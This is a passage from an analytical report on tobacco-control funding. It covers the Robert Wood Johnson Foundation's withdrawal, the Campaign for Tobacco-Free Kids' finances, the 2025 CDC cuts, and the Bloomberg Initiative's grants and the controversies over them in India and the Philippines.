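With $10 million a year coming from RWJF, the Campaign had hardly needed to raise money. Corr admitted in 2005 that it did not have a very active fundraising department, and it was only then starting to look for more donors. It soon found a much richer donor, and in 2006 it began working abroad as a partner in the Bloomberg Initiative.

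In the year to March 2025, the Campaign took in $72.3 million and spent $48.0 million. About 74 percent of the spending, $35.6 million, went to global programmes, some of them on subjects other than tobacco. The Campaign spent $8.4 million on its other programmes, which covered public information, research and technical help, and youth work. That $8.4 million is well below the 2005 budget of $15 million, even before adjusting for inflation.

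The comparison somewhat understates the Campaign's American work, because the Action Fund shares staff with it but keeps separate accounts. In the year to March 2024, the Campaign paid its vice-president for federal relations $136,671, and related organisations paid her another $111,739, according to ProPublica's *Campaign For Tobacco Free Kids*. The same people serve as officers and directors of both organisations.

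A single year's revenue is a poor guide to the Campaign's size because its revenue varies much more than its spending. It reported revenue of $11.0 million in the year to March 2020 and $75.0 million three years later, while its expenses rose only from $42.0 million to $50.2 million. Much of this variation is due to accounting rules, which may require a charity to record a multi-year grant as income when the donor promises it.

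The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids now depends on large donors even more than it did under RWJF. Its *Financial Report* (2024) shows that two grantors supplied about 95 percent of its revenue in the year to March 2023 and 82 percent the year after. The auditors do not name the grantors, but they are almost certainly Bloomberg's foundation and the Gates Foundation. Grantable's *Campaign for Tobacco-free Kids*, a summary of tax filings, lists $185.8 million in grants between 2020 and 2024, including $161.4 million from the Bloomberg Family Foundation and $16.3 million from Gates. Bloomberg's share of those grants is 87 percent, whereas RWJF supplied about two-thirds of the Campaign's budget in 2005.

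Bloomberg Philanthropies also has a staff member on the Campaign's board, Neena Prasad, who leads its food policy programme. The American Cancer Society's lobbying arm has a seat, as does Mike Moore, who as attorney general of Mississippi filed the first state lawsuit against the cigarette companies.

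## What happened when the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation withdrew?

In 2003 RWJF's new president, Risa Lavizzo-Mourey, decided to wind down the tobacco programmes and concentrate on obesity, according to Open Philanthropy. SmokeLess States closed in June 2004. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids found a richer donor within two years of RWJF's cut, but the state coalitions had no comparable donor to turn to.

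The foundation withdrew in stages. Most of its funding for people campaigning in state capitals stopped in 2004. The Campaign's last regular grant ran until 2007, a programme to help pregnant women quit smoking until 2008, and the research programme until 2009.

### Why the foundation moved on

In April 2007 RWJF pledged $500 million over five years to fight childhood obesity, more than two-thirds of what it had spent on tobacco over nineteen years. PBS News Hour's *New Program Seeks to Curb Childhood Obesity* (2007) reported that Lavizzo-Mourey called obesity one of the largest threats to the nation, if not the largest, and said today's children would "live sicker and die younger than their parents" because of it.

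Tobacco control now had much of what obesity prevention lacked, which explains the change better than the death toll alone. Smoking was still killing about as many Americans as when Schroeder had cited the figure to his board. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Major Commitments Require Vision and Staying Power* (2025) says that in the early 2000s there was no widespread agreement about what might prevent obesity. In tobacco control, researchers had identified policies that worked, and several organisations were campaigning for them. A foundation that thinks its money does most good when a field is new would leave at about this point.

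David Colby, a former RWJF vice-president, argued in CEP's *Addressing Nasty, Widespread Problems* (2015) that foundations cannot afford to pay for widespread change for long, so they should pay for laws and institutions that will outlast the grants. A smoking ban stays in force after the funding ends, while counselling and advertising stop working. Colby was defending a strategy after the fact, but the Campaign's director, William Corr, had said much the same in 2005: "We don't expect any foundation to support us into perpetuity." Corr also told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that the Campaign's new fundraising drive had nothing to do with RWJF's turn to obesity, which is hard to believe because the foundation had just cut its annual support for the Campaign by more than half.

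Colby's argument applies better to smoking bans than to taxes, which inflation erodes. At 2.5 percent inflation, a cigarette tax of $1 a pack loses a fifth of its value in nine years, so someone had to keep asking legislatures to raise it, as the coalitions had been doing.

### Tobacco Policy Change

RWJF still funded a smaller programme, Tobacco Policy Change, which ran from June 2004 to December 2010 and supported organisations in 33 states, according to the foundation. It cost $12 million, or about $1.8 million a year, roughly a fifth of the annual cost of SmokeLess States.

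The new programme was for people the earlier campaigns had largely missed, including those on low incomes, ethnic minorities, tribal nations, and gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people. Few groups from these communities applied in the first round. Staff then travelled to five southern states in five days to ask people about their concerns, and sought advice from about a dozen Native American leaders. Applicants needed experience of policy campaigns, but not necessarily on tobacco. They also had to raise matching funds, as the earlier coalitions had.

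Marjorie Paloma, who oversaw the programme, said in the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's *Leveraging Policy Advocacy Skills to Tackle the Nation's Toughest Health Challenges* (2012) that eighteen states and communities passed clean indoor air laws, four states raised tobacco taxes and three agreed to fund help with quitting through Medicaid. The evaluators at the City University of New York gave higher figures, including 21 grantees with clean indoor air laws and nine that had contributed to tax increases, but they counted grantees, and several grantees may have worked on the same law. As with SmokeLess States, neither count shows which laws would have passed anyway.

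In the last round, RWJF asked grantees to use their skills on a second health problem. South Carolina's tobacco campaigners joined a conservation group that was fighting air pollution from the port of Charleston. A Houston coalition won the city's first clean indoor air ordinance and then promoted exercise in a neglected park. A Kentucky coalition took on radon, a radioactive gas that collects in buildings, and found the work harder because there was no national network to provide training and technical help. That difficulty is decent evidence that the support network for tobacco campaigners was valuable and had survived the 2004 cuts. But some grantees said that working on two causes stretched their staff too thin, and a coalition that divides its time has less of it for tobacco control.

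### What became of the coalitions

In a report covering findings up to June 2010, RWJF's evaluators said the coalitions tended to fade away once the money ran out, but the laws they had helped to pass should endure. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many coalitions closed. Health charities housed many of them, so "fading" may often have meant that the paid staff left and the host organisation carried on with other work.

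Losing funding can do lasting damage, because campaigners take their contacts with them when they leave. *Barriers to raising taxes on tobacco products in Uganda* describes how advocates' salaries depended on time-limited grants from foreign funders. As advocates left, the campaign lost momentum on taxes because it no longer had their personal ties with finance ministry officials.

In the United States, however, new laws kept coming. Sparks had warned that further policy change might become less likely without more money for state coalitions. Yet she found that smoke-free laws were spreading with a momentum nobody had expected in the late 1990s. By April 2006, 461 towns and cities had banned smoking in workplaces, restaurants or bars, and 135 of them had banned it in all three. The cancer, heart and lung charities were paying for much of the local campaigning, and RWJF still contributed.

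The share of Americans covered by workplace smoking bans also rose, from close to 30 percent in May 2004, by the SmokeLess States office's estimate, to 57 percent in 2009. The two figures may define a ban differently, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it. Some of these laws must have come from campaigns that RWJF funded before 2004. Others show that a campaign can continue after its first funder leaves if it has become popular enough for other donors to take over.

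*Master Settlement Agreement (MSA) Spending and Tobacco Control Efforts* comes closest to a study of state capacity across those years. Jayani Jayawardhana and colleagues used the strength index from the ASSIST evaluation, which combines 41 measures, for 1999, 2002, 2004 and 2006. Between 1999 and 2006, 14 states moved up the ranking and 13 moved down. SmokeLess States closed between 2002 and 2006, but North Carolina's score rose from −1.101 to 0.633 over that period, apparently because the state had begun spending settlement money on preventing teenage smoking.

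The researchers were studying settlement payments, not foundation grants, so they did not test the effect of RWJF's departure. The index is also not well suited to such a test, because it has only one reading after 2004 and its average is close to zero by construction, so it might miss a decline that affected every state equally. The researchers found that states receiving more settlement money per person tended to have weaker tobacco control. The settlement let states spend the payments as they liked, and many used them for scholarships or to close budget deficits. The SmokeLess States coalitions secured at least $10 million of the settlement money for tobacco programmes, far too little to replace RWJF's grants.

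Some local coalitions survived on state money. Indiana set up a tobacco agency in 2000 that supported them for a decade with less than a fifth of the funding the CDC recommended. Jay, Torabi and Spitznagle (2012) recount in *A Decade of Sustaining Best Practices for Tobacco Control* that the legislature abolished the agency's executive board in 2011 despite broad public support.

### The plateau of 2004 to 2009

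About 20.9 percent of American adults smoked in 2004. The rate fell to a low of 19.7 percent in 2007 but was back to roughly its 2004 level by 2009. The federal survey had also shown a rise from 25 to 25.5 percent between 1993 and 1994, so RWJF's evaluators were wrong to describe the later increase as the first ever measured. Still, the long decline had stalled just after the campaign's main private funder began to leave.

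Other funders were cutting back too. By October 2003, eight months before SmokeLess States closed, 24 states had cut their spending on prevention and help with quitting, according to *Tobacco Settlement Seen as Opportunity Lost* (2004). They included California, Massachusetts and Florida, which had some of the most successful programmes in the country. The American Legacy Foundation received its last settlement payment in 2003 and was cutting its budget by $10 million to $20 million a year, more than the yearly cost of SmokeLess States. Meanwhile, the cigarette companies were spending billions on discounts.

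Washington State offers a rough way to separate these causes. Its coalition lost its SmokeLess States money by the end of 2004, while the state's own tobacco programme was growing. The table uses figures from *Effective Tobacco Control in Washington State*.

| Year | Adults who smoked, Washington | Adults who smoked, United States | Washington's tobacco programme, per resident |
|---|---|---|---|
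| 2001 | 22.5% | 22.7% | $2.51 |
| 2002 | 21.5% | 22.4% | $2.90 |
| 2003 | 19.8% | 21.6% | $4.30 |
| 2004 | 19.5% | 20.9% | $4.25 |
| 2005 | 17.6% | 20.9% | $4.81 |

Smoking in Washington kept falling in 2005 while the national rate stayed flat. This is only one state and one year, and the state's survey results vary a lot from year to year (the rate apparently rose by more than three points between 1995 and 1996). But it suggests that the state budget mattered more than the foundation's grant, as one would expect from the sums involved.

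State budgets do not fully explain the plateau either. States raised their spending by 20 percent, to $717.2 million, for the 2008 fiscal year, according to Relias Media's *Tobacco prevention spending*, but adult smoking still rose in 2008 and 2009. Programmes that states had cut in 2003 may have needed years to recover, or something else may have kept the smoking rate up.

The coalitions reduced smoking mainly by getting laws passed, so their closure would have raised it only by preventing or delaying new ones. Some states may have missed a tax increase because they had no coalition, but nationally smoking bans were spreading faster than before. RWJF's departure probably accounts for a small part of the plateau at most. Adult smoking had also been flat in the early 1990s, when the foundation's money was arriving, and it fell from 19 percent in 2011 to 10.8 percent in 2023, when RWJF was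 a minor funder. If timing alone is not enough to blame the foundation for the plateau, it is also not enough to credit it with the decline that came before.

### A partial return

State funding had fallen again. By 2011 only Alaska and North Dakota met the CDC's recommended level, even counting federal grants, according to the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Report finds deep decline in funds for smoking prevention* (2011). In April 2013 RWJF, still led by Lavizzo-Mourey, returned with $8 million for a three-year partnership, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2013). The cancer society and the heart association each added $1 million for state and local work, which RWJF matched out of its grant. The partnership had the familiar aims of higher taxes, smoke-free laws, help with quitting and effective FDA regulation. The grant came to less than $3 million a year, compared with the $10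 million a year RWJF had given the Campaign before 2004.

RWJF later adopted a ten-year strategy that took up the concerns of Tobacco Policy Change. The strategy supports organisations close to the people whom tobacco harms most, such as Black and Native Americans, people on low incomes, and residents of the South and Midwest. *RWJF catalyzes progress toward a more equitable commercial tobacco control movement* (2025), CCHE's mid-course evaluation of the strategy, found that these organisations had become more visible nationally and had made the large groups more aware of their communities' concerns. ("Commercial" tobacco excludes the tobacco that some tribes use in ceremonies.) But small and grassroots organisations were still at a disadvantage in getting money and in deciding how the movement spent it. These findings are about who takes part in the campaign, and do not show whether fewer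 people in those communities now smoke.

The assessment looked back over five years, so the strategy probably began around 2020 and should run until about 2030. In July 2026 the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation's tobacco page still said that the foundation "is working to reach communities" that have benefited less from falling smoking rates. That wording had not changed since November 2024, and the page listed no new grants. RWJF therefore probably still funds some tobacco work, on a much smaller scale than in the 1990s, but the public evidence is thin. The foundation's *Childhood Obesity* describes a $1 billion commitment, from 2007 to 2025, to the cause that replaced tobacco. That commitment lasted almost as long as the tobacco campaign.

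### The federal cuts of 2025

The movement lost a much larger funder on April 1, 2025, when the Trump administration laid off the remaining staff of the CDC's Office on Smoking and Health. The office had supported every state's tobacco programme, and it ran Tips from Former Smokers, an advertising campaign that had helped more than a million people quit. The administration cancelled most of that year's advertisements and cut short the national survey of young people's tobacco use. The grants to states expired on April 28.

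These grants came to about $85 million a year (American Lung Association, 2025), roughly nine times the annual cost of SmokeLess States before adjusting for inflation. They made up a tenth of the funding for state tobacco programmes overall, but 1.6 percent in California, 64 percent in Rhode Island and 73 percent in West Virginia. Raze, a West Virginia programme in which teenagers discouraged one another from smoking, lost all its funding. Virginia expected to close its telephone quitline, for which it had used federal money. Every job in the Texas programme depended on federal funds.

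The withdrawals of RWJF and federal funding did different kinds of damage. RWJF had concentrated on laws, which stayed in force after it left. Much of the federal money paid for services, such as telephone counselling, that end when the funding does. Some laws also have little effect without paid staff. The 2009 act gave the FDA power over tobacco, but Gray-Lkhagvadorj (2025) describes in *2025 U.S. Tobacco Industry Interference Index* how the administration removed the leaders of the agency's tobacco centre and withdrew its proposed ban on menthol cigarettes. She called on civil society and local governments to step in.

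The states do not seem to have done so. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Broken Promises to Our Children*, as it stood in July 2026, put their prevention spending at $728.6 million, down $36.2 million from the year before. The earlier total, which must have been $764.8 million, is close to the state money in the Lung Association's figures for 2025, so the fall probably came after the federal cuts. Washington's programme spent $4.81 per resident in 2005 but had less than $1 per resident in 2025, even with its federal grant.

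Philanthropy does not appear to have filled the gap either. The public record shows no foundation offering to replace the state grants, and the existing organisations are too small to do so. The $8.4 million that the Campaign spent outside its global programmes in the year before the cuts would have covered about a tenth of the amount cut.

The federal government later restored some of the money, but New York had already reduced its tobacco programme's staff, according to Colangelo (2026), in *Amid federal anti-tobacco cuts, NYS gets 'F' for prevention programs*. On Long Island, uncertainty about funding led the Lung Association to narrow its work to the groups that tobacco companies target most. In January 2026 the association was asking New York to cover the shortfall from the more than $1 billion a year the state receives in tobacco taxes and settlement payments. It was also still campaigning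 to reopen the CDC office.

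## How does the Bloomberg Initiative work, and how have governments received it?

Michael Bloomberg began paying for tobacco control abroad in 2006, two years after RWJF closed its state coalitions. As mayor of New York, he had signed a ban on smoking in bars and restaurants, and his administration raised the cigarette tax, ran anti-smoking advertisements and gave away nicotine patches. Smoking in the city fell from 21.5 percent in 2002 to 13.9 percent in 2014, according to Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Michael R. Bloomberg Commits $360 Million to Reduce Tobacco Use*. The Bloomberg Initiative promotes much the same policies in low- and middle-income countries, where about 80 percent of the world's smokers live.

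### Five rounds of money

Bloomberg has committed his money in five large rounds. The Christian Science Monitor listed the first three when he announced the third.

| Announced | Commitment | Intended period | Bloomberg's total by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2006 | $125 million | Two years | $125 million |
| July 2008 | $250 million, with $125 million more from the Gates Foundation | Five years for the Gates money | $375 million |
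| March 2012 | $220 million | Four years | More than $600 million |
| December 2016 | $360 million | Five years | Nearly $1 billion |
| February 2023 | $420 million | Four years | $1.58 billion |

Bloomberg's own five sums add up to $1.375 billion, about $205 million less than the total Bloomberg Philanthropies announced in 2023. Bloomberg Philanthropies is the umbrella name for his foundation and his personal and corporate giving. The totals roughly match through 2016, so the gap arose later. Campaigns against teenage vaping in the United States, which he began to fund in 2019, probably explain much of it.

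A third of the 2023 round, $140 million, also goes to those American campaigns. The other $280 million, or $70 million a year, is for poorer countries. The previous round came to $72 million a year, if it lasted the five years Fortune (2016) reported. RWJF spent an average of about $37 million a year in one country, whereas Bloomberg's programme covers more than 110.

The 2023 funding should run out in early 2027. Bloomberg Philanthropies' *Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use* still lists it as the latest round, and there was no public sign of a renewal by early December 2026. Bloomberg did add a $20 million Accelerator Fund in June 2025 for countries where progress had stalled.

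The Gates Foundation remains the other large donor. According to its tobacco page, it has committed $498 million since 2008, some of it through the Initiative. The two donors coordinate by region, and Gates concentrates on Africa and Southeast Asia.

### The partners

Seven organisations carry out the work. The World Health Organization (WHO) advises governments and tracks which policies each country has adopted. The CDC Foundation, a charity that supports the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, coordinates the Global Adult Tobacco Survey. By March 2012 it had completed the survey in more than a dozen countries, home to 675 million smokers. The Johns Hopkins Bloomberg School of Public Health, named after its donor, does research and trains people who work on tobacco policy. The University of Illinois at Chicago, where RWJF had funded Chaloupka's work on cigarette prices, is also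 a partner.

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids advises on laws and helps run the grants programme. Its first partner in the programme was the Paris-based International Union Against Tuberculosis and Lung Disease (the Union), which says it helped manage the grants from 2006 to 2023. Vital Strategies, a New York health organisation that also runs media campaigns, then replaced the Union. Vital Strategies took its name in January 2016, when the World Lung Foundation, one of the Initiative's original partners, joined with the Union's North American branch.

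Under this arrangement, one donor funds the people who recommend the policies, the people who campaign for them and many of the people who measure the results. RWJF's programmes had a similar overlap. The overlap matters more when the result is an estimate of how much smoking a law prevented than when it is the law itself, because anyone can read the law's text.

### Six measures out of a treaty

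The Initiative could base its programme on the Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, the first international treaty devoted to public health, which the WHO's member states had adopted in 2003. By July 2008, 157 countries had ratified it, and it now has 182 parties.

Some of the treaty's articles are precise. Article 11 gives countries three years to put health warnings on packs, which should cover at least half of the main display areas and must cover at least 30 percent. Article 13 requires a comprehensive ban on tobacco advertising within five years, unless a country's constitution prevents it. But the treaty sets no penalties for countries that fall behind, and it covers so much else, from smuggling to help for tobacco farmers, that a health minister with a small staff could reasonably ask where to start.

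In early 2008 Bloomberg and the WHO published MPOWER, a package of six measures drawn from the WHO's tobacco control treaty (Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, *Michael Bloomberg and Bill Gates Join to Combat Global Tobacco Epidemic*, 2008). The letters stand for monitoring tobacco use, protecting people from smoke, offering help to quit, warning about the dangers, enforcing advertising bans and raising taxes. The WHO grades each country on each measure. It recommends that taxes make up at least 75 percent of the price of the most popular cigarette brands.

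The grades made the treaty much easier to fund. A grantmaker can see that a country has good warnings but no smoking ban, pay a local group to campaign for the ban, and check a few years later whether the grade has changed. Ministers can also compare their country's grades with those of its neighbours.

The treaty includes a provision for governments to address alternatives to growing tobacco, but none of the measures in the MPOWER package covers farmers. This omission later caused trouble in India and the Philippines, where the Initiative's opponents emphasized farmers' livelihoods.

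### What a grant involves

The Bloomberg Initiative to Reduce Tobacco Use holds two grant rounds a year, according to its *Tobacco Control Grants Program*. The open round accepts proposals from any low- or middle-income country. Each proposal should address a gap in national policy on one of four MPOWER measures (smoke-free places, warnings, advertising bans or taxes) or on protecting health policy from the tobacco industry. The strategic round is only for ten priority countries: China, India, Indonesia, Bangladesh, Pakistan, Vietnam, the Philippines, Brazil, Ukraine and Mexico. China and India together have nearly 40 percent of the world's smokers. Russia was one of five countries the Initiative focused on from 2013, but it is not among the current ten.

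A call for proposals due in February 2026 offered grants of $50,000 to $250,000 a year, according to fundsforNGOs, a site that lists grants. A separate programme pays up to $400,000 over a maximum of two years for services that help people quit, such as national telephone lines. Both government agencies and charities can receive grants.

By April 2013 the Initiative had made 500 grants worth $100 million in more than 70 countries, according to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Bloomberg Initiative Marks Milestone in Global Fight Against Tobacco* (2013). The average grant was $200,000, close to what a SmokeLess States coalition had received in a year. The grants totaled about a sixth of what Bloomberg had committed by then. Some of the rest was for later years, and much of it presumably paid for the partners' own staff, surveys and advertising.

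The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *International Tobacco Control Grants* explains that applicants who pass a first selection receive a detailed analysis of their project, with recommendations. Campaign staff then negotiate the plan and budget with them, sometimes during a visit of about two days. The Campaign can end a grant at any time, and any support from a tobacco manufacturer voids it immediately. Grantees must obey their own country's lobbying laws and may not support or oppose candidates for office.

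Many funders set terms like these, and a group that has never run a national campaign may welcome the advice. But the terms also give an office in Washington a large say in what groups in Dhaka or Manila campaign for.

### Why Bloomberg pays for advocacy himself

The IRS has long treated foreign laws as legislation, so the tax on foundation lobbying also applies abroad. RWJF's coalitions relied on matching funds for lobbying, but Bloomberg can pay for lobbying with his own money.

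Bloomberg Philanthropies stated on its web page about the Initiative around 2020 that its advocacy and political activities "are supported by Mike Bloomberg personally", with none of the money coming from the Bloomberg Family Foundation. LittleSis, a database of connections among powerful people, preserves the passage. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Michael Bloomberg's Unprecedented Leadership in Global Tobacco Fight Will Save Millions* (2006) also described his first commitment, $125 million, as a personal donation.

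The family foundation is still a large funder of tobacco control, and the Campaign's main one. The foundation can pay for work that does not count as lobbying, and Bloomberg can pay for lobbying with his personal money, so a campaign for a tobacco tax or a smoking ban can continue after a bill reaches parliament.

This arrangement lets outsiders see what the family foundation gives the Campaign, but not how much Bloomberg himself spends on political work or where. A private foundation has to list its grants in a public tax return, while an individual can generally keep his gifts private. The distinction between foundation and personal money comes from American tax law and means little abroad, where a government that objects to foreign money in its politics will object to both.

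### A fund for lawsuits

Tobacco companies can challenge a law under international trade and investment agreements as well as in a country's own courts. Philip Morris brought such a case against Uruguay in 2010 over its rules on cigarette packs. A small country might give up its law because of the legal costs alone, and other governments might then decide not to pass similar laws.

Bloomberg was helping Uruguay with its legal fight well before he set up a fund for such cases. Kelly Henning, who leads his public health work, wrote in *Supporting Uruguay in their Fight Against Big Tobacco* that Bloomberg Philanthropies and its partners were aiding the country's legal efforts. Reuters reported in March 2012 that part of that year's $220 million would pay for legal fights by countries such as Uruguay. In March 2015, at a conference in Abu Dhabi, Bloomberg and Gates launched the Anti-Tobacco Trade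 Litigation Fund, with $4 million to help developing countries defend their tobacco laws.

Uruguay won in 2016, and its president, Tabaré Vázquez, said it had done so "with Michael Bloomberg as an ally". The quote comes from Bloomberg's own press release, so it is weak evidence, but the claim is plausible because the help went to a specific need at a time when Uruguay might have settled. The fund began five years into the dispute, so it can't deserve most of the credit. It may be most valuable as a deterrent, since a company has less reason to threaten a poor country that can get help paying its lawyers. The fund's $4 million is about 0.25% of Bloomberg's total for tobacco control.

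### From a grant to a cigarette pack in India

India's health warnings are one of the better-documented cases of a rule that followed Bloomberg's grants, because the Indian government investigated the funding. In June 2016 the intelligence wing of the home ministry drafted a secret three-page note about Bloomberg Philanthropies and sent it to senior officials, including some in the prime minister's office. Reuters revealed the note's contents in *Bloomberg charity scrutinized by India for anti-tobacco funding, lobbying* (2017).

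Indian officials had charted the flow of money from Bloomberg Philanthropies to the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, and from the Campaign to five Indian organisations licensed to receive foreign funds. They believed that Bloomberg's charity was using these groups to lobby and had already won larger warnings on cigarette packs. A parliamentary panel had recommended that warnings cover 50 percent of a pack's surface, more than double the existing size. The health ministry wanted 85 percent. The cigarette companies protested, but in 2016 the Supreme Court ordered them to follow the ministry's rule.

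In December of that year Bloomberg Philanthropies listed the 85 percent warnings among the policies that countries had passed with its support. The officials investigating Bloomberg also thought his money had helped, but both sides had a reason to think so. Bloomberg wanted to show results, and the home ministry was building a case about foreign interference. The officials did not explain how the lobbying had worked, and neither side showed that the health ministry would have settled for 50 percent without it. The money reached groups that wanted the rule, but an Indian ministry and an Indian court took the last two steps toward it.

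### India's case against the money

The officials who wrote the note accepted that nobody could fault the stated aim of freeing India from tobacco. They objected that foreigners were paying for lobbying against "an established economic activity". Tobacco brought governments nearly $5 billion a year, and the officials feared economic harm to 35 million people. They could also rely on the Foreign Contribution (Regulation) Act of 2010. It controls which organisations may take money from abroad and bars its use for activities that the government considers harmful to the national interest.

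Grantees then began to lose their licences. In October 2016 the home ministry refused to renew the licence of the Institute of Public Health in Bengaluru. An official told Reuters that the note was one of the reasons, but the institute heard only of a "field agency report". In April 2017 the ministry withdrew the licence of the Public Health Foundation of India, a much larger body that the Gates Foundation supported, saying it had used foreign donations to lobby on tobacco policy. Two branches of the Voluntary Health Association of India also lost theirs, according to The Wire, and a Tata hospital wrote to the home ministry in protest.

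The Public Health Foundation of India (PHFI) denied lobbying journalists or members of parliament. In Governance Now's *PHFI denies lobbying with parliamentarians on tobacco control policy* (2017), it pointed out that the government had helped to create it in 2006 and that it ran projects for the health ministry with foreign money. Nonprofit Quarterly (2017) quoted it as saying that it had done its tobacco work at the ministry's request or to carry out existing policy. The Gates Foundation said only that it required its partners to obey the law.

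That reply shows that one Indian ministry was using foreign-funded groups to help with its tobacco programme while another was punishing them for it. "We don't see tobacco as an economic activity," a health ministry official told Reuters.

The tobacco industry's role is less clear. Parts of the home ministry's note resembled the tobacco lobby's arguments, particularly about farmers, but an official denied that companies had prompted the investigation, and Reuters reported no evidence that they had. Prime Minister Narendra Modi's government had been tightening control of many kinds of foreign-funded groups since 2014, including Greenpeace and the Ford Foundation, so it could have investigated the tobacco-control groups without the industry's prompting.

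A country is entitled to limit foreign money in its politics, and most do in some form, but the government's case was weak in how it applied the law. The government did not tell the Institute of Public Health what the institute had done wrong. It gave the Public Health Foundation its licence back after about a year without explaining why it had taken the licence away, The Wire (2018) reported. By then the investigation of Bloomberg's charity had reportedly found no malpractice. The objection to foreign influence was also selective, since Parliament had voted in 2018 to exempt political parties from scrutiny of foreign donations received as far back as 1976.

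A dispute in Delhi that year gave the critics a better argument. In November 2018 S.K. Arora, the city's chief tobacco control officer, barred a Bloomberg grantee called the Socio-Economic and Educational Development Society (SEEDS) from working on tobacco there. He said it had not disclosed its funding and project details for seven months. SEEDS replied that it had submitted details of its planned activities in April and that the office had misplaced them. But it also told the city that its contract with Bloomberg and its funding partners might delay the release of some financial details. A public official asked to cooperate with a foreign-funded project has good reason to want those details. Within weeks the city transferred Arora, who had won a WHO award that year, and his successor lifted the ban without giving a reason.

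The Wire reported that some of the smaller groups had suspended their tobacco work and cut staff positions before their own status was clear. Something similar happened under ASSIST in the 1990s, when managers in states that had never faced a complaint still became more cautious. The threat was worse in India because a group that loses its licence can no longer receive money from any foreign donor.

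India's rules have since become stricter. The Supreme Court upheld 2020 amendments that tightened control of foreign funding, and in March 2026 the government proposed a further bill. JURIST's *India faces criticism over proposed expansion of foreign funding rights on NGOs* (2026) reported that the bill could restrict groups from passing on grants and lower the limit on administrative costs. Human Rights Watch (2026) reported that in June the home ministry adopted rules giving it sweeping powers over the activities, management and leadership of foreign-funded groups. These measures apply to groups working on any cause, but they are a serious obstacle for a programme that works by paying local organisations.

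Bloomberg has stayed on good terms with the health ministry. In 2025 the ministry won one of his awards for global tobacco control for helping people to quit, which does not require lobbying.

### The Philippine inquiry

The Philippine dispute was over a grant to the country's Food and Drug Administration (the Philippine FDA), which in 2016 was preparing to regulate electronic cigarettes and had little money for it. Ana Rivera, the director in charge, later told lawmakers that her office had 4 million pesos for the year. The agency applied to several donors, and in December it signed an agreement with Vital Strategies for up to $150,430 of Bloomberg's money, or about 7.5 million pesos. The Philippine government was to add an estimated $335,864.

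The project ran from February 2017 to June 2020, and the Union managed the grant. The agency spent about 3.5 million pesos on temporary staff, who studied how other countries regulated such products. It spent some of the rest on laboratory chemicals and computer systems, and returned 1.6 million pesos. In December 2020 the government issued its rules on vaping products and heated tobacco products, which warm tobacco without burning it.

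Two members of the Philippine House of Representatives, Deogracias Savellano and Estrellita Suansing, had asked about the grant at a public consultation that October. Savellano represented Ilocos Sur, a tobacco-growing province. Their resolution led to hearings in March and June 2021 and to a draft report by the House Committee on Good Government and Public Accountability.

The lawmakers made one serious argument among several weak ones. The Union wanted poorer countries to ban electronic cigarettes and heated tobacco, and its grant had paid for the people whose research went into the rules. Nobody would accept this if the donor were a cigarette company. The agency had also not disclosed the grant until members of Congress asked about it, and according to the Manila Bulletin, it at first denied receiving one. The contract gave the donors no control, but Representative Rufus Rodriguez thought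 this didn't matter because no donor would put such control in writing.

Rolando Enrique Domingo, the head of the agency, replied that the law allowed it to accept grants, that the money had gone into an official fund, and that government auditors had found nothing wrong. The agency had promised the donors a regulatory system without saying whether it would ban or permit the products. An assistant commissioner of the Civil Service Commission, which oversees the conduct of officials, agreed that the grant was lawful. He said it would have been illegal for the donor to interfere directly in writing the rules, but it had not done so.

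The agency's decision is better evidence of its motives than either side's account. It rejected local anti-smoking groups' call for a total ban and chose to regulate the products, as a January 2020 law already required. A captured regulator would probably have moved closer to its donor's position. The grant may still have influenced smaller decisions, such as which foreign rules the temporary staff studied, but that possibility received little scrutiny at the hearings.

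The committee concluded more than its evidence supported. It accepted that the agency could legally take grants but called this grant improper, and it thought officials might be liable under laws against graft and gifts. It also suggested that the donors might have broken a 1979 law on foreign agents, although it doubted that their work counted as political and had never asked the justice department whether they were registered. Its most sensible recommendations were to review the agency's budget and to stop regulators from taking foreign private grants without registration and disclosure.

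Although the lawmakers worried that $150,430 from a health charity would bias a health agency, the same draft was more lenient about donations from tobacco companies, which the government regulates. A 2010 government circular, in keeping with the treaty, restricts officials' dealings with tobacco companies and gifts from them. The committee argued that the circular was void because the head of the Civil Service Commission had signed it without his colleagues' authority, and wanted the government to accept tobacco donations under certain restrictions.

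Several of the critics had their own ties to the industry. Valderama (2022), in *Emasculating the FDA*, reported that some of the agency's critics had gone on sponsored trips to tobacco facilities in Europe. Villaruel (2021), in *Philippines*, reported that pandemic aid from a foundation that distributed Philip Morris money had reached places or organisations linked to Rodriguez, Savellano, Suansing and two other critics. Ulysses Dorotheo, who heads a regional anti-smoking alliance, told Villaruel that Philip Morris's charitable giving in the Philippines rose from about $2.9 million in 2019 to $13.4 million in 2020. Dorotheo also cited a 2014 company presentation, published by Reuters, that listed Bloomberg's foundation among the opponents the company needed to counter.

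These reports have a conflict of interest too. The Union paid for Valderama's story on behalf of STOP, an industry watchdog that Bloomberg funds, and the Campaign supported the programme that produced Villaruel's. Both stories disclosed this support. The trips and donations are specific enough to check, but they do not prove that Philip Morris arranged the inquiry. Lawmakers from tobacco provinces had reason enough of their own to object. PCIJ, a Philippine centre for investigative journalism, counted 48 members in the bloc from tobacco regions that backed a rival vaping bill.

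That bill moved responsibility for the products from the Philippine FDA to the trade department. The House passed it in May 2021, between the two hearings on the grant, and it became law in July 2022. Dorotheo thought the inquiry was meant to discredit the FDA so that Congress could take that responsibility away from it, and the timing supports him. Domingo resigned in January 2022 and told Valderama that the fight against tobacco was "really tiring".

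The grant was a poor use of the Initiative's money. It paid for a few temporary researchers and let the agency's opponents claim foreign influence. The government was already supposed to be paying about two-thirds of the project's cost. If it had paid the temporary staff itself and used the grant for laboratory equipment, the lawmakers would have had much less to complain about.

### Who the policies cover now

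The WHO's 2025 report found that 6.1 billion people, more than three-quarters of the world's population, live under at least one MPOWER measure, up from about 1 billion in 2007. New Vision's *Global tobacco control drive gets sh71b injection* reports that the Initiative counts 328 strong national policies, up from 60 in 2007. Both figures cover all countries, including some that would have acted without Bloomberg's help.

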